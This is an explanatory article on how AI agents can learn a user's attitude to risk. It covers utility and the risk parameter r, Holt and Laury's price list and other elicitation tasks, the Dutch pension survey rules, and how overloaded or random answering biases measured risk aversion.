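# Learning a User's Preferences Through Short Questions, and Why Complex Preference Tasks Overload People

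## What an agent has to learn about its user

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person with little supervision, such as booking, buying or investing, whereas a chatbot would only give advice. To do these tasks well, the agent needs information about what the person wants. Researchers use the term preference elicitation for getting this information by asking people questions or giving them choices to make. Economists have long done this with volunteers in laboratories, but designers of AI agents now have to do it with people who came to get a task done, such as booking a trip.

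Suppose the trip involves one connection and the agent finds two itineraries. The first has a long layover: the journey takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours with probability 0.6. The second has a short layover. With probability 0.4 everything runs to time and the journey takes 8 hours, but with probability 0.6 a delay or a missed connection stretches it to 20. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities that OpenAI helped to fund, use these figures as an example. Both itineraries average 15.2 hours, so the average cannot settle the matter. Some travellers would take the long layover and a book. Others would gamble on the 8 hours, and the agent has to find out which sort of traveller it is booking for. (Airlines may not let it finish the job: in November 2026 United banned AI agents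 from booking for travellers, citing security risks and federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.)

### The user model, and what a wrong one costs

A user model is the agent's stored estimate of what one user wants, together with the uncertainty of that estimate. Two agents might each estimate a 60% chance that their traveller prefers the long layover, one from the habits of travellers in general and the other from watching its own traveller choose the long layover on 30 trips out of 50. The first agent has good reason to ask a question, while the second has learned that its traveller's choice varies from trip to trip. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026), a paper on household assistants that act unprompted, also distinguishes how likely a user is to want something from how sure the assistant can be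 of that likelihood, and argues that how sure the assistant is should change what it does next.

A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may spend the person's money before they can catch its mistake. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover, on a ticket that may be nonrefundable. The agent followed the instruction, but its user model lacked a preference that the traveller had never thought to mention. Asking about everything would not solve the problem. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, points out that an agent defeats its own purpose when it asks for what it could have inferred from the user's history.

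An agent with no information about a user's attitude to risk acts on whatever attitude its underlying language model has. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine language models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of a larger or a smaller number, averaging ten. When choosing for a human, Kimi K3 accepted as few as about 7.8 sure tokens instead of the gamble, and Claude Opus 5 about 8.0. GPT-5.6 required 9.5 whether the tokens were for a human, another AI or itself, which on the experiment's scale of offers amounts to indifference to risk. The tokens could not be exchanged for anything, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to such gambles may not predict what a model does as an agent. Still, products may differ in how much risk they take for a traveller who has not stated a preference.

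### Preference, utility and the risk parameter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as a person preferring X to Y. People do not have a preference between every pair of options, and mostly do not need one. Someone who knows which of five things she likes best does not need to rank the other four. Where a preference is missing, a little reflection may supply it, reflection may be able to settle it in several ways, or the options may differ in respects that the person cannot weigh against each other. A user pressed for an answer will usually give one anyway, so an agent can store a preference that did not exist before the question.

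Utility is a number that represents a person's preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers more. Nineteenth-century economists used the word to mean a quantity of pleasure, which they thought determined preferences. Modern theorists start from the preferences and construct numbers to fit them.

A gamble, which economists also call a lottery, is an option whose payoffs come with stated probabilities, so both itineraries are gambles. The standard way to value a gamble is by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Risk attitude is how much average payoff a person will give up to avoid uncertainty, or to get it. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate it with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one, and both know they have a 50% chance of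 getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and would certainly get one at the dull restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the dull one. An assistant that had learned only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, so it would choose wrongly for one of them.

To put a number on the difference, economists often use a formula with constant relative risk aversion. For an amount of money x greater than zero,

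u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), for r ≠ 1,

where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, the risk parameter. At r = 1 the natural logarithm of x takes the formula's place. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, explain the division by 1−r: without it, utility would fall as money rose whenever r exceeded 1.

When r = 0, utility equals money. Every extra dollar counts the same and the person goes by the average, which makes them risk neutral. When r is above 0, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so a possible loss weighs more than an equal possible gain and the person is risk averse. Below 0 each extra dollar adds more than the last, and the person is risk seeking. Take an even chance of $100 or $4, which averages $52. The formula gives the sure amount that each person would find exactly as good as this gamble, known as the certainty equivalent:

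| r | Sure amount as good as the gamble |
|---|---|
| −1 | about $71 |
| 0 | $52 |
| 0.5 | $36 |
| 1 | $20 |
| 2 | about $7.70 |

"Constant relative" means that the amount a person wants grows in proportion to the prizes. If both prizes are multiplied by ten, the person with r = 0.5 wants $360 instead of $36. Holt and Laury estimate r from the row at which someone switches to the riskier gamble in an ordered table of choices. But they found that their subjects became sharply more risk averse when large prizes were paid in cash.

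A value of r also doesn't carry over easily from dollars to flights. The formula needs a quantity that people want more of, so an analyst might count the hours that the journey leaves free out of a 24-hour day. For a traveller with r = 0.5, the short layover is then as good as a journey certain to take about 16 hours and 10 minutes, which is nearly an hour longer than the short layover's average journey. If the analyst counts the free hours out of two days instead, the same r makes that difference only a quarter of an hour, although nothing about the traveller has changed.

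Some choices fit no value of r. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Offered either $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Offered either a 0.11 chance of $1 million or a 0.10 chance of $5 million, most take the chance of $5 million. The second pair is the first with a 0.89 chance of $1 million removed from both options, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers the certain million must also prefer the 0.11 chance of $1 million.

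Even where the formula fits, r has a further ambiguity. A person who takes a small certain sum over a slim chance of a fortune may dislike risk or, as Mikaelson and colleagues observe, may have no use for a fortune. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep value and risk attitude separate for this reason, and illustrate it with a third diner, Tate. Tate is risk neutral but dislikes the food at the fashionable restaurant, and so books the dull one, as Kate does. An agent that saw only the two bookings would treat Tate and Kate alike, and would then misjudge one of them on a question about layovers.

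A separate dispute is whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine Pat, who reaches the airport three hours early, and Matt, who allows one hour although he hates waiting and missing flights as much as she does. An agent that gets Pat to the airport later, but still in time for her flight, does her no harm if her caution is only a way of catching planes, but it wrongs her if she minds the risk itself. An agent that serves as her proxy should therefore learn her attitude in some detail. An agent that serves as a tool, with risk settings fixed by its developer, needs only enough information to pick the right setting. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards tools.

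### Evidence about a user

A user's stated preferences are the ones they report, in answer to a question or in an instruction, while their revealed preferences are the ones that best explain their actual choices. (In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists have not followed him.) Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a rating of last month's itinerary. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the agent infers preferences, such as past bookings. Both what users say and what they do can mislead an agent: a traveller who says she hates layovers may keep booking them, and her record may show a long layover that she took only because the other flights had sold out.

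Ellis and Huang compared preferences shown through choices with preferences stated in writing. Their 267 participants, all adults in the United States, chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 similar choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's first 13 choices and predicted 74% of the new ones. Another copy received the written instructions and predicted 71%. With no information about the participant, the model predicted 65%. Two past choices from the harder questions were as useful for prediction as the full written instructions.

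The problem was how participants wrote their instructions. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the same 13 choices, predictions from that description were 73% accurate, so well-chosen words can carry most of the information. Participants who made more Allais-type reversals were harder to predict from either their choices or their written instructions, and accuracy fell more with the instructions. People were also poor at judging which agent would predict them better. Excluding ties, 56% delegated their decisions to the more accurate agent, which was not reliably better than chance.

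The three-point margin is small, and the design favoured choices because the new gambles closely resembled the old ones. An agent that books flights will rarely have a record of choices so similar to the new one. The experiment also tested free-form instructions, which require the user to decide what to mention. A short question about one layover spares the user that decision, but the result does not show how well such questions would have done.

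Any of these measures should be both reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result again. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish two forms of reliability: consistency when the identical question is repeated, and consistency when an equivalent question is asked in other words. A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose a tired traveller always clicks the itinerary at the top of the screen. If the agent always lists the long layover first, her answers will agree perfectly from week to week, but the agent will learn nothing from them about her attitude to risk. Swapping the order would expose the problem. The reverse case is harder to spot, because a question may concern the right thing and still draw answers so erratic that a single one is nearly worthless.

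### Three steps, and a proposal

Clatterbuck and colleagues divide the work of matching an agent to its user's risk attitude into three steps: eliciting behaviour or judgements about decisions under uncertainty, fitting a model of the risk attitude behind them, and using the model to choose actions the user will approve of. For the flight, the agent might ask about layovers or look up past bookings, turn the result into a value of r or a rough label such as "cautious", and then book. Mistakes in one step carry into the next. If the answers reflect fatigue or confusion, a better method of fitting the model will only describe that fatigue or confusion more exactly, and the agent will book on the basis of it.

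Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two approaches to the first two steps. In direct preference elicitation, the agent gives the user structured choice tasks, typically lists of gambles, and computes a precise risk parameter from the answers. The researchers advise against this. They argue that the tasks are demanding enough to overload people, and that the resulting parameters vary with the size of the stakes, the probabilities and the method. A model tuned finely to such answers will fit their noise. The researchers would rather start with a coarse classification, based on a single self-rating of willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and refine it through observation and simple feedback. For instance, the agent could ask after a few trips whether the layover was too long, too short or about right. It would apply what it learns about flights only to flights, and not to how it handles the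 user's savings.

This approach requires little work from the user, and an early error is easy to correct. But two travellers in the same class get the same layover until feedback separates them, and one of them may miss a connection in the meantime. Ellis and Huang's experiment also gives some support to computing r. When they fitted the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula to each participant's 13 choices, it predicted 75% of the new ones, as did the language model that saw the same data. A computed r is therefore useful at least for predicting choices between more gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues did not test their scheme on users, and they call for further research on it. Its value depends heavily on how badly demanding tasks distort people's answers and on how much information a few easy questions can recover.

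## Measuring risk attitude through choices between gambles

Direct preference elicitation starts with a task in which each possible answer corresponds to a known range of r. In *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, Crosetto and Filippin (2013) identified Holt and Laury's multiple price list, an ordered table of choices, as the most popular of these tasks by citations.

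### The ten rows

Each row of Holt and Laury's basic version offers a choice between a safer gamble, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The prizes are the same in every row, but the chance of the higher prize, which is 1 in 10 for both gambles in the first row, rises by a tenth with each row. The subjects saw the prizes and the chances, which the experimenters explained as throws of a ten-sided die. The table below adds each gamble's average payoff, which the subjects did not see, and the value of r at which the two gambles in a row are equally good.

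| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average of the safer gamble | Average of the riskier gamble | r at which they are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
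| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | none |

A risk-neutral person compares only the average payoffs, so they choose the safer gamble in the first four rows and switch in row 5. A risk-averse person switches later, and a risk-seeking person switches earlier. Everyone should have switched by row 10, because the choice there is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. A person who still picks the $2.00 has probably misunderstood the task.

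Someone who compares the averages in every row has to calculate twenty of them, but people seem to save effort. Holt and Laury noticed that their subjects often began with the easy rows at the top and bottom, and did most of their crossing out near the row where they switched.

### From the switching row to r

Row 7 shows where the numbers in the last column come from. Take a person with r = 0.68. In the formula for constant relative risk aversion, money is then raised to the power 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. (The formula also divides by 0.32, but it does so for both gambles, so the comparison comes out the same without that step.) The expected utilities are

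safer gamble: 0.7 × 2.00^0.32 + 0.3 × 1.60^0.32 = 0.7 × 1.248 + 0.3 × 1.162 ≈ 1.22

riskier gamble: 0.7 × 3.85^0.32 + 0.3 × 0.10^0.32 = 0.7 × 1.539 + 0.3 × 0.479 ≈ 1.22

This person is indifferent between the two gambles in row 7, although the riskier one pays about 85 cents more on average. Anyone with a lower r chooses the riskier gamble, and anyone with a higher r chooses the safer one.

The same calculation for row 6 gives indifference at an r of about 0.41. So a person who makes six safe choices and switches to the riskier gamble in row 7 has an r between about 0.41 and 0.68. A person who makes seven safe choices and switches in row 8 has an r between 0.68 and 0.97. Holt and Laury chose the prizes so that four safe choices would correspond to an interval centred on zero, from −0.15 to 0.15, and six to an interval roughly around 0.5, a value that earlier researchers had estimated from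 auctions.

Some people switch back and forth between the safe and risky gambles. Holt and Laury counted the safe choices, wherever in the list they fell, because even these subjects mostly had a clear dividing point with a few stray answers on either side. An agent that recorded the first switch instead would interpret one stray risky choice in row 2 as extreme love of risk.

The list sorts most people into only a few groups. In the sessions with 175 students and business-school staff at three American universities, 26% of subjects made four safe choices when the small prizes were real, 26% made five, and 23% made six, so three-quarters fell into three intervals. Finer distinctions require more rows. For instance, a row with a 65% chance of the higher prize would split the interval for six safe choices at about 0.54. But this would add an eleventh question, and the people it is meant to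 separate would find its two gambles almost equally attractive.

### What one slip does

Suppose a user would make six safe choices if she answered carefully, but ticks the safer gamble in row 7 by mistake. Her count rises to seven. If the agent stores the midpoint of the interval for that count as her risk parameter, it records 0.83 instead of 0.55.

Later the agent has to choose for her between a sure $50 and a gamble with an even chance of $100 or $20, which averages $60. At r = 0.55, the gamble is worth about as much to her as a sure $52, so the agent should take it. At r = 0.83, it is worth only about $47, so one misplaced tick makes the agent take the $50 instead.

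If her r really is 0.55, the agent's mistake has cost her the equivalent of $1.60, the difference between a sure $51.60 and a sure $50, which she would hardly notice. But the loss grows in proportion to the prizes, so the same mistake with amounts a thousand times larger would cost her the equivalent of about $1,600.

Even if she made no mistakes, her answers do not determine whether she would prefer the gamble to a sure $50. Across the interval from 0.41 to 0.68, the sure amount she would value as much as the gamble falls from about $54 to slightly under $50. An agent that stored the whole interval would recognise the $50 offer as a close call and could ask her about it, whereas one that stored only the midpoint would take the gamble with more confidence than her ten answers justify.

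### The list as flights

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent could build such a list from the choices it will actually have to make. Their two itineraries can serve as row 4. The one with the long layover takes 14 or 16 hours, and the one with the short layover takes 8 or 20. To build the whole list, the agent keeps these four journey times and raises the probability of the shorter time on each itinerary from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

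The averages are equal in row 4, so a risk-neutral traveller is indifferent there and takes the short layover from row 5 on. A traveller who chooses the long layover in row 5 and switches to the short one in row 6 has an r between about 0.51 and 1.02 if the analyst measures outcomes, as before, by the hours left free in a 24-hour day. If the analyst counts free hours in two days instead, the same choices give a range from about 1.9 to 3.9.

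For flights, then, r adds little to the answers themselves. The agent can record that this traveller needs somewhere between a 50% and a 60% chance of a smooth connection before she will risk the short layover, and apply that to similar trips if it has a reasonable estimate of how likely a connection is to fail. The last row, a certain 14 hours against a certain 8, is still useful because a traveller who chooses 14 has probably misread the screen.

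Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that users who just want a ticket will make errors or give up before finishing ten screens of choices about layovers. They mention a slider as one remedy. The user drags it to the point where she would switch from one option to the other, so she makes one decision instead of ten. But she can't switch back and forth on a slider, so the agent loses one of its few signs that she has not understood.

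Crosetto and Filippin take a milder view. They chose their five tasks, including the price list, partly because they were quick to run and did not burden subjects heavily. Both judgements may be right, since laboratory volunteers have set aside an hour to take part and an agent's user has not.

### Tasks with fewer or simpler choices

Ordered gamble selection reduces the task to a single decision. In the version by the economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, the person picks one gamble from a short list in which the average payoff and the spread rise together. Every gamble has two equally likely outcomes, so the person has to find at most five averages, each the midpoint of two amounts. Crosetto and Filippin used the following amounts in euros. The last column uses the same formula for r as before.

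| Gamble | Even chance of | Average | r of a person who picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4 or €4 | €4.00 | above 2 |
| 2 | €6 or €3 | €4.50 | 0.67 to 2 |
| 3 | €8 or €2 | €5.00 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| 4 | €10 or €1 | €5.50 | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| 5 | €12 or €0 | €6.00 | below 0.20 |

Eckel and Grossman's task is about as precise as the price list in the middle of the range of risk attitudes, but much coarser at the ends. Gamble 5 has both the highest average payoff and the widest spread, so risk-neutral and risk-seeking people all choose it, and the task can't distinguish between them. About a third of Holt and Laury's subjects had an r below 0.15 by the price list, and this task would put all of them in the same group. Researchers still use it, though. Goossens (2025) used it to compare Dutch pension professionals with a sample of the general population.

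An ordered set of gambles can look like an everyday choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of the menus Americans use to choose their retirement investments, and reproduce one from the broker Charles Schwab with a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive portfolio. From 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year with a worst loss of 14%, and the aggressive one 10% a year with a worst loss of 44%. Travel sites already show their top three flights, and an agent could choose the three so that the user's pick reveals something about her attitude to risk.

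An investment question also requires one decision. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote an example from a German survey by the economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues. The respondent imagines winning €100,000 in a lottery. A bank then offers an asset equally likely to double or halve in value over two years, and the respondent decides how much of the winnings to invest, in steps of €20,000.

The calculation is harder than it looks because the respondent has to compare six pairs of outcomes. Investing €60,000, for example, leaves her with either €160,000 or €70,000. If only the windfall matters to her, investing all of it implies an r below about 0.56. Investing €80,000 implies 0.56 to 0.72, €60,000 implies 0.72 to 1, and €40,000 implies 1 to about 1.6. Investing nothing implies an r above 4.9. The question therefore separates cautious people well, but it can't distinguish mildly risk-averse people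 from risk-seeking ones, because they all invest everything. A person with large savings may also invest more than her r would suggest, since losing half the windfall would barely change her finances.

Laboratory versions let people choose any amount, which yields a single value of r instead of an interval. In Crosetto and Filippin's version, each subject had €4 and could invest any part of it in a lottery that returned two and a half times the stake with probability one half, and otherwise nothing. A subject who invested €2 would have an r of about 0.32, and one who invested €1 an r of about 0.67. The two decimal places can overstate the precision of these estimates, because people tend to like round numbers and may invest half simply because half seems sensible.

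The random pairs method asks the user to make many simple decisions. She sees two gambles, says which she prefers, and moves on to the next two. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider this the easiest method to explain. But the user still has to work out the average payoff of both gambles in each pair, and because the prizes and probabilities both change from one pair to the next, working out one pair doesn't help with the next.

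These answers are harder to analyze because there is no switching row to look up. A single answer shows only whether a person's r is above or below one value, which is 0.68 for row 7 of the price list. After a dozen pairs, some of her answers may also contradict each other. An analyst therefore assumes that people usually choose the gamble with the higher expected utility. The analyst then calculates how probable the person's answers would have been for each possible r, and keeps the r that makes them most probable. Ellis and Huang estimated an r for each participant from 13 pairs, which gives a rough idea of how many answers such a fit may use.

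The precision of the estimate depends on how many pairs of gambles people choose between, and which ones. Almost everybody takes the safer gamble in row 1 of the price list, so a pair like that reveals little about a person's risk attitude. An algorithm can improve precision by choosing each pair based on earlier answers.

Crosetto and Filippin also tested their own task, which needs no stated probabilities. The subject sees a square of 100 boxes, one of which contains a time bomb, and a program collects one box a second until the subject presses stop. Each box is worth 20 cents, but if the bomb is in one of the collected boxes, the subject gets nothing. A risk-neutral person stops at 50. By the usual formula, a person who stops at 33 has an r of about 0.5. A person who stops after 50 is risk seeking, so the task covers risk seeking, which the ordered gambles and the investment question leave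 out. The bomb task would probably not suit a travel agent's customers, but showing a risk growing on a screen could be useful in other interfaces.

### The case for the tasks

All these tasks produce numbers on a common scale. Two people who switch in row 7 have made the same ten choices, while a self-rated willingness to take risks of 6 out of 10 may mean different things to different people. The common scale also allows a rough check of one method against another. Crosetto and Filippin used it to show that estimates of r differ greatly from task to task, which makes it hard to treat r as a fixed fact about a person.

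Economists also like these tasks because they can pay people according to their choices. Holt and Laury's subjects knew that the experimenters would select one of the ten rows at random and play the chosen gamble for money, so they had a reason to answer every row honestly. *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) explains that real consequences give people a motive to respond truthfully, while a self-rating relies on their honesty and self-awareness. In that study of 4,282 Dutch residents, one participant in five received money for one randomly selected decision, and those who did earned about €77 on average.

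An AI agent would probably not pay its users to answer questions, and unpaid choices can differ from paid ones, so a product may lose this advantage of the laboratory. Bokern and colleagues add that there is little evidence that paid choices measure risk preferences better than self-ratings do.

The last and most practical argument is that once the agent has a value for r, it can rank any monetary options whose payoffs and probabilities it knows, as it did with the sure $50 and the gamble. To rank options from a self-rating of 6, somebody would first have to decide which choices a 6 corresponds to.

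### The Dutch pension rule

The Netherlands has written this last argument into law. Its new pension system requires pension providers to survey their members about how much investment risk they are willing to take. All schemes must move to the new system by 1 January 2028, according to Analist.nl's *Helft HR-professionals mist zicht op pensioenoverstap* (2026). The Staatsblad's *Besluit toekomst pensioenen* (2023), a decree of 22 June 2023, requires the survey to yield at least the group's degree of relative risk aversion. This is the r of this section, which Dutch pension economists usually write as gamma. Providers must review the risk attitude they have set for members at least every five years, and the Staatscourant (2023) says that funds must also give the survey results to the Dutch central bank.

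Dutch law does not prescribe a method. *Leidraad risicopreferentieonderzoeken* (2023), a guideline from the Dutch financial conduct regulator, AFM, lists price lists and investment tasks among the methods that can qualify if a provider uses them well. A general question about willingness to take risks does not qualify on its own, because it yields no value of r and so cannot be translated into an investment policy. Clatterbuck and colleagues would have an agent begin with a coarse self-rating of this kind, which a Dutch fund could use only alongside a quantitative method.

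The AFM wants such surveys to be short and easy, with moderate chances such as 50–50 rather than 99 to 1, and with amounts that members can read as net pension income. It also wants the options to cover a wide range. If the riskiest option has 80% in risky investments, members who want 80% and members who want 100% will both choose it. Eckel and Grossman's last gamble has this problem. The AFM also expects a survey either to allow inconsistent answers or to test understanding in some other way, so that the provider can see who was confused. It acknowledges in its guideline that there will always be a trade-off between ease and precision.

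*How much risk are participants willing and able to take with their pensions?* (Kortleve, 2025) describes surveys that the company PGGM ran for several pension funds. Members watched a short video and then set their risk level on a scale from 0 to 10, while the screen showed how their expected pension and the range of possible outcomes changed. About 10% of those invited completed the survey. Roughly 20% of the respondents chose a high level of risk but then answered a control question by saying they wanted no risk at all. PGGM excluded them from the analysis.

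A fund can tolerate some random mistakes in its members' answers because it sets a policy for a whole age group, and the mistakes partly cancel out in the average. An agent that books or invests for one person cannot average across people, and it cannot exclude its user for making mistakes.

Kortleve also found that many members were comfortable with a broad range of risk. Someone might prefer a risk level of 5 and be content with anything from 2 to 8. An agent that stored only the 5 would have no record that a 7 was also acceptable.

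## How an overloaded user yields a wrong risk parameter

Random mistakes cancel out in a pension fund's average only if they are equally likely in either direction, and in a price list they usually aren't. Suppose a user would choose the riskier gamble in eight rows out of ten. A lapse of attention could make her look more cautious than she is in any of those eight rows, but bolder in only the other two.

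Decision noise is economists' term for variation in a person's answers that doesn't come from their preferences. One source is cognitive overload, which occurs when a task requires more attention or calculation than the person can or will give it.

### From too little effort to a wrong number

For each row of a price list, the user has to read two pairs of prizes and their chances, compare the two gambles and choose one. If they look about equally good, or if she has already done thirty rows and wants her ticket, she may tick a box without comparing them carefully. In *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, Belzil and Jagelka (2025) assume that people weigh the effort of a choice against its benefits, perhaps without being aware of it, and that someone who puts in less effort than a row needs will pick one of its gambles at random. The agent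 then receives ten ticks, some of which reflect the user's attitude to risk and some of which are random, and it can't tell which are which.

Suppose the user would make k safe choices if she answered all ten rows carefully, but flips a coin in a share e of them. The careful rows contribute (1−e)k safe choices on average. There are 10e coin flips, and half of them land on the safer gamble, which adds 5e. The expected number of safe choices is therefore

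(1−e)k + 5e.

With e = 0.4, a user who would make 7 safe choices if careful makes 6.2 on average, and one who would make 3 makes 3.8.

| Safe choices if careful | Average with e = 0.2 | Average with e = 0.4 | Average with e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 5 |

Coin flips pull the count towards five, half the number of rows, so cautious users look bolder than they are and bold users look more cautious. Statisticians sometimes do something similar on purpose, pulling a noisy estimate towards the population average to make large errors rarer. But coin flips pull the count towards five whatever the population is like.

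These are averages, but a single user's count is always a whole number. For the user whose careful count is 7, the most likely count with e = 0.4 is 6. She has a 28% chance of getting the right count, a 58% chance of looking too bold and a 14% chance of looking too cautious. If the agent sees six safe choices on Holt and Laury's list, it records an r of 0.55 instead of 0.83 and will take some gambles for her that she would turn down.

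Asking her to fill in the list again doesn't solve the problem. If she answers ten such lists with the same inattention, the standard deviation of her average count falls from about 1.3 rows to 0.4. But the average settles at 6.2 instead of 7, so the agent becomes more confident in a wrong number. Belzil and Jagelka warn that standard corrections for measurement error fail for the same reason. Those corrections use repeated measurements to remove errors that vary between measurements, but this error is in the same direction every time.

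A shorter task can have the same problem. On Eckel and Grossman's menu of five gambles, a risk-neutral user who chooses carefully picks the last one. If she picks at random 40% of the time and carefully otherwise, she will choose one of the other four in 32% of cases, and each of those makes her look more risk averse than she is. No option makes her look less risk averse, so her mistakes can't cancel out.

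### The same people on two lists

Several experiments had found that people who scored lower on tests of cognitive ability were more risk-averse. In *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues suspected that the lower scorers were only making more mistakes, on lists where mistakes look like risk aversion. They tested this by giving the same people two lists with different midpoints.

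Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of Danish adults aged 18 to 80 to take part online, for real money. In the first list, the safer gamble offered an even chance of 30 or 50 crowns. The riskier one offered an even chance of 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rose from 60 to 220 crowns over the ten rows. A risk-neutral person would make two safe choices on this list. About a year later, 1,396 of the participants answered a second list, on which a risk-neutral person would make five. But most people are somewhat risk averse. Someone with an r of 0.25, close to the sample average, would make three safe choices on the first list and at least six on the second. Choosing by coin flip would therefore raise her number of safe choices on the first list and lower it on the second.

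The participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 puzzles in which they completed a pattern of symbols. On the first list, people with higher puzzle scores made fewer safe choices, with a correlation of −0.07 among 1,756 people. On the second list, they made more, with a correlation of 0.11 among 1,142 people. The same reversal appeared among the 905 people who had usable answers to both lists. Attitudes to risk can change in a year, but that would not easily explain why the correlation changed sign. More likely, the layout of the lists produced the correlations.

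Both correlations are too small for an agent to use a test score to correct one user's answers. A puzzle score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.14 fewer safe choices on the first list and up to 0.2 more on the second. But the reversal matters for how an agent treats people who find numbers hard. It should book them the long layover if they really dislike risk more than others do, but if they only make more mistakes on a lopsided list, it would be giving them longer journeys that they don't want.

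Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, asked whether the same explanation holds across the literature. They combined 62 effect sizes from 30 studies and found no credible association between cognitive ability and risk aversion. Tasks that make errors look like risk preferences could explain the correlations reported in individual studies. An earlier meta-analysis had found a small association for gambles with only gains and none for gambles with losses. The two reviews therefore differ on whether any association remains, but in both it is small at most.

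Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues also suggest that designers work out, before recruiting anyone, how a task would classify a person who answers entirely at random. One of their examples is a 20-row list by Dohmen and colleagues. Each row offers a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of $300 or nothing, and the sure payment rises from zero to $190 in steps of $10. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble in the first 15 rows and is indifferent in the 16th. Someone who flips a coin for each row takes the gamble in only ten rows on average, and so looks risk averse. The table below applies this check to four lists, using the usual formula for r.

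| List | Safe choices of a careful risk-neutral person | Average safe choices of a coin flipper | r that this average implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury, 10 rows | 4 | 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| First Danish list, 10 rows | 2 | 5 | about 0.5 |
| Second Danish list, 10 rows | 5 | 5 | about 0 |
| Dohmen and colleagues, 20 rows | 4 or 5 | 10 | about 0.4 |

A person who hasn't read any of the rows could therefore be scored as risk neutral or clearly risk averse, depending on the amounts the designer chose. An r of 0.4 would also look normal to an agent, since careful people often produce similar values.

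Instead of answering at random, an overloaded person might use one of two shortcuts that Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues describe. Someone who looks only at the worst possible outcome takes the sure payment in every row of Dohmen's list, and someone who looks only at the best outcome takes the gamble in every row. Both answer consistently, so an agent would record the first as extremely cautious and the second as extremely bold. Andersson and colleagues may have had such participants. To filter out inattentive people, they dropped everyone who chose the same side in every row, and their first analysis covered 1,756 of the 2,334 people who had completed the experiment. Their results hardly changed when they put the dropped people back in. An agent would still have to decide how to treat such a user, because it cannot tell from ten identical answers whether she is very cautious or was clicking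 down one column.

The pull towards the middle could also come from people who switch halfway down a list because the middle seems a sensible place to do so. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that much of the earlier evidence fits this habit as well as it fits random error. The habit would distort r in the same direction but would not produce inconsistent answers, so an agent that looked for inconsistency would miss it.

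### Fifty-five choices by 1,224 students

The Danish lists show that errors can distort a measured risk attitude, but with ten answers per list it is hard to say by how much for any one person. Belzil and Jagelka reanalysed an experiment on education financing that had much more data on each person. In it, 1,224 Canadians in their last year of high school each made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. Paper booklets showed the chances as pie charts, and the students received money for one choice drawn at random.

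Thirty of the choices came from three price lists like Holt and Laury's, but with larger prizes. In one row, the safer gamble paid $40 or $32 and the riskier one $77 or $2. The other 25 came from five lists of five rows each, built from gambles like Eckel and Grossman's. Belzil and Jagelka call the first design simple and the second complex, although both involve the same kind of choice. Unlike the complex lists, the simple lists start and end with an easy row and visibly raise the chance of the higher prize from row to row.

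The difference shows in the raw answers. In an ordered list, the riskier gamble becomes more attractive with each row, so someone who has switched to it has no reason to switch back. Nearly 90% of the students never switched back on the simple lists. On the complex lists, where the equivalent rule applies, two-thirds broke it at least once, even though these lists had fewer rows.

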